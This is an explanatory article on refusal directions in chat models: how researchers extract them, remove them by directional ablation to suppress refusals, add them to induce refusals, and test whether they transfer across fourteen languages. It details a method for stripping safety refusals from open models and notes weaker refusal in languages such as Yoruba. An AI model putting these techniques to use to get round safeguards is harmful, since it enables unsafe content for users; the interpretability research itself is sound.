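# Refusal directions across languages, model sizes and reasoning models

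## What a refusal direction is and how it was found in English

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which requests the model refuses differ from those it answers. Chat models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen answer most requests but decline those their developers class as harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour in 13 open chat models to one direction per model. The models answered most harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. The prompts were in English, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Later experiments on other languages, on models of different sizes and on models that reason before answering reuse the 2024 method with small changes.

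### From a request to the first word of an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. To write an answer, it appends its prediction to the text and predicts again. The models discussed here are transformers, which process every token through a sequence of layers. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion adjustable parameters, has 32 layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and the output of a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It is a list of thousands of numbers, and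 so a point in a space of thousands of dimensions.

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, which adds markers before the request to open the user's turn and a few tokens after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. These closing tokens are the same for every request, but attention can carry information about the whole request to their positions. The model predicts the first token of its answer at the last of these positions. Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal at the closing tokens.

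Models learn to refuse late in training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may respond to a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it further on example conversations that include refusals, or on human preferences. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names reinforcement learning from human feedback as the typical method. In this method, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The 13 models studied in 2024 included some trained each way.

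### Extracting the direction

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful instructions from published safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran each model on both sets and recorded the activations at every layer and at every closing template token. For each combination of layer and token they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts, averaged them over the harmless prompts, and subtracted:

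d = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts)

This vector is the difference-in-means. A model with 32 layers and five closing tokens yields 160 such vectors, one for each layer and token, and the next step was to choose one.

The choice relied on a quick measure of refusal. Each model family opens its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability that a model assigns to those tokens at the start of its answer, the first-token refusal score is

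score = log(P / (1 − P))

With natural logarithms, a P of 0.5 gives a score of 0, a P of 0.9 gives about 2.2 and a P of 0.1 gives about −2.2. Using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, the researchers picked the vector whose removal lowered the score on harmful prompts the most. They excluded any vector that didn't raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero when added, and any whose removal noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because directions there lie close to particular output words, and removing one might only stop the model from writing "I". The chosen vectors came from layers between about a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the models.

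The two sets of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the models refuse them, so the subtraction cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and they use "refusal direction" as a label for what the vector does.

### Removing it and adding it

Write r for the vector d shrunk to length 1. Directional ablation replaces every activation x by

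x' = x − r(r·x)

where r·x, the dot product, measures how far x extends along r. The operation deletes that extent and leaves everything at right angles to r alone. Arditi and colleagues applied it at all layers and all tokens, so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere. Activation addition is simpler, x' = x + d, and they applied it at all tokens but only at the layer from which d came.

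As a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations average (5, 3) on harmful prompts and (2, −1) on harmless ones. The difference d is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). An activation at (4, 2) has a component along r of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so ablation subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2).

| Activation | Extent along r | Cosine similarity with r | After ablation |
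|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean (5, 3) | 5.4 | 0.93 | (1.76, −1.32) |
| Harmless mean (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0.18 | (1.76, −1.32) |
| Single prompt (4, 2) | 4.0 | 0.89 | (1.6, −1.2) |

The two means end up at the same point, as they would with any numbers, because they differed only along r. Addition instead moves an average harmless prompt to where the average harmful one was, since (2, −1) plus (3, 4) is (5, 3).

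Cosine similarity, in the third column, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It compares only their directions. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. For (4, 2), whose length is about 4.47, it is 4 / 4.47, or 0.89. After ablation it is 0. Cosine similarity can also compare two extracted directions, such as one from English prompts and one from German. If these were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity would be 0.96. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0, so even a moderate value indicates that the two directions have something in common.

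Subtracting d also suppresses refusal, but it disrupts the model's ordinary answers more than ablation does. It moves the harmful mean to the harmless mean, and the harmless mean to (−1, −5), where no ordinary prompt would lie. In Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues measured the prediction error on the model's own ordinary answers as 0.195 before any intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction.

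Ablation has its own weakness, because it assumes that zero is a neutral amount of r. If both means in the example were shifted to (8, 7) and (5, 3), d would stay the same, but a typical harmless prompt would have a component of 5.4 along r, which ablation would set to 0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection in general terms and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation.

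### What the two interventions test

Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. If a model stops refusing harmful requests without the direction, refusal depends on it. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient. A harmless request gives the model no other reason to refuse, so if it refuses after a researcher adds the direction, the addition must have caused the refusal. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) applied both tests, under these names, to versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B that they had shrunk by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. In each case, they found a single direction that passed both tests.

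More than one direction may pass both tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal have different directions with a large common component. Ablation would also mean little if removing any direction had the same effect. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, and found that removing random directions moved a first-token score by at most 0.02.

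### How researchers score refusal

The first-token score doesn't require a full answer, so testing hundreds of candidate vectors takes little compute. It works when refusals begin alike, as in the Qwen2.5-Omni outputs, where all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". It is wrong when a model opens politely and refuses in the second sentence, or opens with a refusal phrase and then complies. The token list also has to suit the language. For each language they studied, Wang and colleagues built a separate list from the first tokens that were frequent and distinctive in answers to harmful prompts.

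Reading the whole answer avoids some of these errors. The crudest way is to search it for stock phrases. A better one is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI that judges separately whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. It judges harm and refusal separately because a harmless answer can be either a refusal or ordinary help. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested refusal detection against human labels with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are refusals with the share of refusals that are flagged. WildGuard scored 88.6 out of 100, GPT-4 92.4 and a keyword search 66.3. On harmful prompts alone, WildGuard scored 94.0. Rao and colleagues report that some answers remain a challenge, including selective refusals, refusals that redirect the user, and answers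 that refuse at first and then comply. The human annotators agreed substantially but not completely on refusal (a Fleiss kappa of 0.72, where 1 is full agreement).

WildGuard is less dependable outside English. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, describes WildGuard's treatment of refusal as built for English. In the multilingual tests in *SingGuard* (2026), WildGuard detected 64% of harmful prompts in one collection and 39% in another. Detecting harmful prompts is a different task from detecting refusals, but these results support Wang and colleagues' decision to translate every answer back into English before classifying it. Their compliance rates therefore include both translation errors and WildGuard's classification errors.

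A compliance rate also gives full credit to an answer that is willing and useless. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to correct this, has a language model grade each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the ratings for specificity and convincingness run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer rated 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.625. On 1,361 answers that five people had rated, StrongREJECT's scores differed from the human rating by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for a search for refusal phrases. When the phrase search misjudged answers, it nearly always scored them too high, counting many that the raters thought worthless as successes. StrongREJECT was less accurate on answers with some harmful content, with an average error of 0.196.

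*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), an independent comparison of six automated judges, found that StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% of one set of English answers and 93.0% of another, ranking second on both to a newer judge, JADES. Even with high agreement, StrongREJECT mixes willingness with ability, so a small model, or a model working in a language it handles badly, can score low without refusing anything.

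### The result in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on 100 harmful instructions not used to extract the direction. They scored the answers by searching for refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. Without intervention, the models refused nearly everything. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals across the models and led most of them to produce unsafe content. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca, often with invented reasons. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

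Removing the direction does more than suppress stock refusal phrases. Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence word for word afterward when asked to.

Results on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, fit less well with the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. The ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests given alone, but with only 22.6% when they followed its default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed (74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one), even when the researchers gave it Llama-2's prompt. Since a written instruction can restore much of Llama-2's safe behaviour after the direction has been removed from every layer, the model probably has some way to refuse that does not depend on this direction. The direction may therefore be necessary for these models to refuse a request given alone,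 but probably not for all refusals.

Ablating the direction barely affected the models' general ability. The researchers made the ablation permanent in each model and reran six standard benchmarks. On the five that cover knowledge, science questions, common sense and school mathematics, the average loss was under 1%. The largest drop was Qwen 7B's, from 48.1% to 41.8% on the mathematics test. Scores on the sixth, TruthfulQA, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are closely related to refusal, so a change in scores is unsurprising.

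These results suggest that safety training of this kind leaves a model's harmful capabilities in place and adds a refusal that a small change can remove. The intervention taught the models nothing new, and they could still produce unsafe answers. It is less certain how useful those answers were, because Llama Guard 2 checks for unsafe content and does not grade its quality. In four model families, Arditi and colleagues also compared the direction from the chat model with activations in its base model. The cosine similarity was already high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. So safety training seems to have attached refusal to a distinction that the model had already learned, although the result would be the same if the direction encodes harm and not refusal.

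All 13 models begin their visible answer immediately after the template. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that such a model must choose between refusing and complying before its first response token, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought and could make that choice at any point in it. For a reasoning model, the closing template tokens might therefore be too early a place to extract the direction. The 2024 experiments covered a wide range of model sizes but were not designed to measure the effect of size, and the 2024 paper warns that larger and proprietary models may behave differently. Every harmful prompt used to find the 13 directions was in English, so the results could not show whether a direction tracks the refusal of harmful requests in general or only of those in English.

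## Fourteen languages: removing and adding a direction taken from another language

Wang and colleagues extracted refusal directions from prompts in one language, removed or added them while a model answered prompts in another, and counted how often the model complied. Their experiments, presented at NeurIPS 2025, test two hypotheses. The English-centric hypothesis is that a direction extracted from English also controls refusal in other languages. The stronger universality hypothesis is that directions from all the languages a model can handle are roughly equivalent, so a German direction should also work in Korean and English.

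Earlier findings left it unclear whether a refusal direction taken from English would work in other languages. Language models share some internal representations across languages and often seem to use English as an intermediate step when processing other languages, so an English direction might well work in them too. But models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in another language, which could mean that each language has its own refusal mechanism.

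### The PolyRefuse prompts

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse to give a model the same requests in every language. They used Google Translate to translate the English prompts of the 2024 study into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. Including English, the fourteen languages come from seven families and use seven writing systems.

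The researchers then extracted a direction for each language much as Arditi and colleagues had done in English, again from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Before sampling, they dropped every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score, which means that the refusal tokens of that language had less than half of the model's first-token probability. The test set has 572 harmful prompts in each language, including those that the models answer.

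### Compliance before any intervention

Wang and colleagues first measured how often three chat models complied with the test prompts when nobody had altered their activations.

| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
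| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

With 572 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points for a rate near 10% and 4 points for a rate near 50%. Most of the differences among European languages in Llama-3.1 8B are therefore too small to interpret. The gap between English and Korean is far larger than chance would produce. Yoruba differs clearly from the other languages in all three models.

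The paper highlights compliance rates above 10%. Gemma-2 9B exceeds that rate in one language, Llama-3.1 8B in four and Qwen2.5 7B in ten. Yet Wang and colleagues class only Yoruba as safety-misaligned and the other languages as safety-aligned. They chose German, Chinese and Thai as source languages partly because these were safety-aligned, although Qwen2.5 7B complied with 13.5%, 14.9% and 21.0% of harmful requests in them. In these experiments, "safety-aligned" can only mean that a model refuses most harmful requests in a language, and it may still comply with about one in five.

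### Removing the English direction

To test the English-centric hypothesis, the researchers ablated the English direction in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families while the models answered prompts in each of the 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, including Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, which had refused reliably in many languages beforehand. Whether a language used the Latin alphabet made no evident difference.

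In Yoruba, Gemma-2 9B's compliance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.87. That is a smaller rise than in the other languages, but the model had less refusal to lose. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, corrects for this ceiling by dividing the rise by the largest rise possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For Gemma-2 9B in Yoruba, Δ is 0.30 / 0.43, or about 0.70, meaning that removing the English direction eliminated about 70% of the model's refusals. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of Yoruba requests before the removal, so its compliance could rise by at most 17 points, and a raw before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about transfer.

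An ablation might stop a model refusing by damaging it. Wang and colleagues checked for this in Llama-3.1 8B with the English vector, whose removal cut the refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.02. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. They then removed two other difference-in-means vectors that the selection procedure had not chosen. Removing the one from layer 12 left the refusal rate at 1.00. Removing the one from layer 3 lowered it to 0.55 but also cut the score on a science test from 52.4 to 32.8. Damage can therefore lower the refusal rate, but removing the English vector did no comparable damage. The check covers only one source language in one model, and the capability tests are in English, so it doesn't show whether the ablated models still worked as well in Thai or Korean.

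### Removing German, Chinese and Thai directions

English might still have been a special case, since most safety training uses it. To check, the researchers extracted separate directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each one in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% across the safety-aligned languages, whichever language the direction came from. In Gemma-2 9B, compliance also rose in Yoruba, from around 58% to over 90%.

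The researchers picked the German vector for its effect on refusals in German, measured with German refusal tokens. Nothing in the selection favoured a vector that would also work in Korean or Arabic, so its success in those languages is evidence that it transfers.

Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also transferred well, according to the paper's appendix, but Yoruba directions mostly did not. The Yoruba direction worked somewhat better in Gemma-2 9B, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. Korean directions transferred even though Llama-3.1 8B complied with 29.2% of Korean requests, so a model doesn't need to refuse almost every harmful request in a language for that language to yield a usable direction. But it apparently needs to refuse more often than these models do in Yoruba. Yoruba directions may instead have transferred poorly because the models know little Yoruba, and the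 data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Ivanova, who works in the same laboratory as some of the original team and extended the tests to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, points out that Yoruba is the only unambiguously low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Polish and Thai, which the original paper groups with Yoruba as mid- and low-resource languages, have far more language-processing tools.

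Wang and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms underlying refusal "seem fundamentally language-independent". Their ablations show that directions from many languages are interchangeable, but this could have two explanations. A model might represent refusal in a form that isn't specific to any language. Or it might convert every prompt into something close to English before deciding whether to refuse, in which case the direction extracted from German prompts would really be an English one. In both cases, a German direction would remove refusals in Korean. The universality hypothesis is therefore compatible with a model that depends heavily on English.

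### Adding a direction

The researchers also did the reverse, adding the English, German or Thai direction while the models responded to harmful prompts. Compliance fell to near zero in most languages and models. In Gemma-2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues take the Yoruba result as a sign that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language without any concept of safety alignment. That seems too strong for Gemma-2 9B, which refused over 40% of the Yoruba requests without any intervention. Adding the English direction halved its compliance, and ablating the direction raised compliance by 30 points. The direction therefore affects refusal in Yoruba, though the model still answers many requests when it is added.

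These results are weaker evidence than the 2024 test on harmless requests, because the models already had some tendency to refuse the harmful ones. Complying with fewer harmful requests also does not show that a model can still tell them from harmless ones. For example, Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, pushed activations along an English direction in Llama-3 8B. The model then refused many more harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, but it also refused all of the harmless ones.

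Arabic is a possible exception to the addition results. Faruna found that adding the English direction to Qwen2.5 7B lowered the refusal rate for Arabic requests, by 10 percentage points at the strongest setting. Wang and colleagues single out only Yoruba as behaving differently. However, the two experiments also differ on how often the unaltered model refused harmful Arabic requests. The rate was 11% in Faruna's experiment and about 84% in Wang and colleagues', based on their reported compliance rate of 16.3%. The gap probably comes from the prompts, the settings or the scoring. Faruna used a strong penalty on repeated words, which can distort answers, and intervened at layer 26, well after the layers where Wang and colleagues found the closest match between languages in this model (about 15 to 19). Some of Faruna's other Arabic figures are inconsistent. A table for Llama-3 8B lists a gain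 of 21 points over a stated refusal rate of 90%, which would exceed 100%. The Arabic result justifies repeating the test with the original procedure, but it is weak evidence against transfer.

### What the choice of prompts could hide

Dropping prompts with negative refusal scores makes sense for finding a refusal direction, because prompts that the model is about to answer carry little of that signal, and including many of them would blur the average. But it means that each direction comes from requests that the model already tended to refuse in that language. The Korean direction in Llama-3.1 8B therefore describes how the model refuses in Korean when it does refuse. It gives no direct information about the requests that the model did not refuse, which matter most for safety. The filter may also make languages look more alike than they are, because it discards many of the cases where refusal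 fails.

The Yoruba prompts that pass the filter may be few or unusual, which could partly explain why Yoruba directions transfer poorly. At Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate for Yoruba, finding 128 refused requests would take roughly 750 harmful prompts. The only refusal token listed for this model in Yoruba is "I", the same as in English, so it may often have refused Yoruba requests in English. A direction extracted from such prompts would not be a clean example of refusal in Yoruba.

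The filter limits which languages can serve as sources, so "any safety-aligned language" nearly means any language in which a model refuses often enough for the extraction to work. The filter does not directly inflate the compliance rates, because it was not applied to the test prompts.

The researchers checked the translations by translating the harmful test prompts back into English and scoring how similar their meaning was to the originals, on a scale up to 100. Dutch scored 91.40, Thai 81.56 and Yoruba 72.41, the lowest of the 11 languages in the table, which omits Chinese and Japanese. If a harmful request lost its harmful meaning in Yoruba, the model was right to answer it, but its answer still counts towards the 82.9%. Translation errors may therefore explain some of Yoruba's high baseline, but probably not most of it.

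Back-translation can also miss changes in grammatical form. In one item, an English command became an infinitive phrase in German and a noun phrase in Polish, neither of which is quite a request. Gemma-2 9B refused both versions before ablation and complied with both afterward, so the change had no visible effect on the result in that case. Still, the prompts are not always what a German or Polish speaker would type.

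A larger gap is in the kinds of harm the prompts cover. Every prompt began as an English request, and the English collections reflect what their compilers thought dangerous. An accusation of witchcraft, for instance, can endanger someone's life in some places but would be treated as folklore in others. PolyRefuse cannot show whether the models would refuse requests involving such harms, or whether the shared direction controls that refusal.

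Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied part of this question in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then rewrote them to fit local idiom and circumstances. In three models, the difference-in-means vectors for the literal and localised versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, so local phrasing seems to change the direction very little. But the researchers subtracted the same harmless average to compute both vectors, which by itself makes them more alike, and the localised questions were adapted from English originals. Oppong and colleagues did not ablate or add any direction, so their results don't show whether a direction from the literal translations would control refusal of the localised questions.

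### What translating the answers could hide

Translating the answers into English before WildGuard scores them can distort the results in either direction. The translation can turn a broken or half-relevant answer into fluent English, or garble a polite refusal so that it reads like an attempt to help. Both errors are more likely in Yoruba than in Dutch, so the scoring is least reliable for Yoruba, where the results differ most.

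A model that barely understands a prompt may reply that it isn't sure what the user means, which fits neither category well. An automatic scorer can count this reply as a refusal, even though it has nothing to do with harm. Faruna read 128 outputs from steered models and found that such replies made up most of the apparent refusals in the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba were genuine. One person did all the labelling, and the proportions may not carry over to Wang and colleagues' outputs. Still, the finding suggests treating small models' refusals in Yoruba with caution, including those that remain after ablation and those that addition seems to create.

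The ablation results have the opposite error, because harmless answers also count as compliance. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the ablated Gemma-2 9B agreed in Korean to produce demeaning material but then wrote a supportive message. They report that this happened in a relatively small fraction of compliant answers. In Ivanova's replication, after ablation of the English direction, the compliance rate in Belarusian was 0.99, while the share of answers that counted as successful attacks was 0.91. An error of this size would not overturn a rise from a few percent to 90%, but two languages with 90% compliance may still differ in how harmful their answers are.

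### What "universal" means here

The main result holds despite these objections. In several models, removing a direction extracted from one language where the model mostly refuses eliminates most refusals in another, and the effect is too large for translation or scoring errors to explain. "Universal" refers to how interchangeable these directions are when used to intervene on a given model.

The pattern of transfer between languages recurs from model to model, but the finding is not about a vector that the models share. The researchers extracted new directions for each model and applied them only within that model. They could not have added a Llama-3.1 8B direction directly to Qwen2.5 7B, because Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and Qwen's have 3,584.

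Universality in this sense also does not imply that a model is equally safe in every language. Llama-3.1 8B answered far more harmful requests in Korean than in English, although ablating directions taken from either language removed refusals in the other safety-aligned languages. An intervention changes the direction for every prompt, whereas an unaltered model has to activate it in response to the prompt itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures outside English mainly to this activation step, because the models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages.

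## Why a shared direction does not prevent failures in other languages

A model can use the same refusal direction across languages and still refuse less often in some of them, because the direction only determines which way an activation has to move for the model to refuse. The same request can move the activation farther in one language than in another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever an activation's projection onto the refusal direction (the dot product r·x) exceeds 2.5. The model refuses a harmful English request that projects to 4 but answers its translation, which projects to 2. Ablating the direction sets every projection to 0, and adding it raises every projection by 3 in this example.

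| Request | Unaltered | After ablation | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | 4, refuses | 0, answers | 7, refuses |
| The same request, translated | 2, answers | 0, answers | 5, refuses |
| A second harmful request in that language | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 6, refuses |
| Harmless, in either language | 0.5, answers | 0, answers | 3.5, refuses |

Both interventions work in both languages, although the unaltered model is less safe in one of them. The model answers the translated request only because its signal falls 0.5 short of the threshold. A real model need not have a sharp threshold, and the example still holds if the probability of refusal rises gradually with the projection.

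### Parallel directions, weaker separation

Wang and colleagues explain the failures outside English similarly. To show that the directions match, they compared the refusal direction from each source language with the difference-in-means vectors of the other languages at every layer and closing template token. Cosine similarity was consistently high near where the source direction was extracted, around layer 12 in Llama-3.1 8B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2 9B. The directions are therefore nearly parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable in interventions.

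But cosine similarity ignores length, so the directions in two languages can be parallel even when the signal is strong in one and weak in the other. In the invented example, the harmful and harmless requests are 3.5 apart in English and 1.5 apart in translation, yet the two difference vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 1.

Wang and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups in English. In other languages the groups were closer together, especially in Llama-3.1 8B, and the harmful prompts that the models had answered fell between the two groups.

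They then tested whether this position affects behaviour. In six languages, they computed the vector from the average refused harmful prompt to the average answered one. Subtracting this vector from answered prompts cut compliance from 100% to 0–25%. Adding it to refused prompts raised compliance from 0% to 20–38% in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, and to 21–100% in Llama-3.1 8B. So moving a harmful prompt between the two regions often changes whether the model refuses it. Some of the averages may rest on very few prompts, since Gemma-2 9B answered only about eight of the 572 German test prompts. The six languages also did not include Yoruba, which had by far the most failures.

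### Testing the account with silhouette scores

To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For one activation, let a be its average distance to the other activations in its own group, such as the harmful prompts, and b its average distance to those in the other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a language is the average over all its prompts. It runs from −1 to 1. If a is 3 and b is 4, s is 0.25. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap so much that a typical prompt is about as close to one as to the other.

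If weak separation causes the failures, languages with lower silhouette scores should have higher compliance rates. The table gives both for five languages, with compliance rates in brackets.

| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4960 (1.9%) | 0.3887 (9.6%) | 0.3063 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.2182 (3.5%) | 0.2406 (13.5%) | 0.2878 (1.4%) |
| Thai | 0.2406 (10.0%) | 0.2142 (21.0%) | 0.2762 (4.5%) |
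| Chinese | 0.2273 (11.9%) | 0.1958 (14.9%) | 0.2831 (3.1%) |
| Yoruba | 0.3165 (82.9%) | 0.2882 (74.0%) | 0.2301 (56.6%) |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the account predicts. Yoruba fits the account only in Gemma-2 9B, where it has the lowest score and the highest compliance rate. In Llama-3.1 8B, Yoruba scores well above German, although its compliance rate is far higher. In Qwen2.5 7B, it has the highest score of the seven non-English languages that Wang and colleagues measured.

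The rank correlation between separation and compliance is −1 if ranking the languages from best to worst separation also ranks them from lowest to highest compliance, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Across the eight languages with scores, it is −0.81 for Gemma-2 9B but only −0.23 for Qwen2.5 7B. Without Yoruba, the Qwen2.5 7B correlation is −0.61. The account therefore has some support among the languages where models mostly refuse, though eight languages are few and the differences between scores are often tiny.

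Wang and colleagues say the exception arises because the harmful Yoruba activations are compact but poorly separated from the harmless ones. This is arithmetically possible because the score depends on the ratio of the two distances. With a at 1 and b at 1.5, s is 0.33, which is higher than the 0.25 in the earlier example even though the other group is much closer. But they don't report compactness and separation separately, so their explanation remains untested. Their explanation also weakens the rest of their evidence, because if compactness can raise Yoruba's score, looser groups could equally have lowered the scores of German or Thai even if the refusal signal was no weaker.

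The choice of prompts is another possible explanation. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so they differ in topic, length and phrasing as well as in harm. A model that understands little Yoruba could still separate them by those features. The silhouette score also uses distances in every dimension, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal. A more direct test would measure how far each harmful prompt projects onto the refusal direction and check whether that predicts which prompts the model refuses.

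### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Wang and colleagues measured separation at the layer and closing template token where they had extracted the refusal direction, which also limits what the separation can explain. If activations there mainly encode whether the model is about to refuse, weak separation may reflect little more than a weaker tendency to refuse. It would not show whether the model had recognised the request as harmful.

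*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) investigated this distinction in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last closing template token. Leaving out the closing template tokens reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B and by smaller amounts in the other two models, which suggests that the refusal signal forms largely at those tokens.

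Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires exceptions to this pattern. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and compared the activations for each with the averages for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the activations were closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness, whether or not the model refused. At the last template token, they were closer to the average for requests that the model had treated the same way.

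This pattern is an average over many prompts. The researchers classified individual requests using the activations at each request's last token. Among the harmful requests that each model had answered, they identified 93.9% as harmful for Llama-2 7B, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 8B and 54.6% for Qwen2 7B. Many failures in the two newer models may therefore begin with a weak representation of harmfulness, even in English.

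Zhao and colleagues next extracted two difference-in-means vectors, a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama-2 7B, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could produce refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

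Since both directions can produce refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed another causal test to tell them apart. They appended a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A direction that raises perceived harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that pushes the model to refuse should favour "No". With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. They report similar results for other wordings of the question.

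These results are good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. The word "No" resembles a refusal, so adding the refusal direction may favour it directly and hide a simultaneous rise in perceived harm. Subtracting the direction has the same problem in reverse. Zhao and colleagues observed such an effect on wording when they subtracted the refusal direction from harmless requests and the model tended to answer affirmatively.

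Refusal could therefore fail in another language because the model doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it represents the harm but produces too weak a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues worked with English data sets, so their results don't show which of these happens in Yoruba or Thai. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their analysis concerns what happens after the model identifies harm.

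### Decoding harm in eighteen languages

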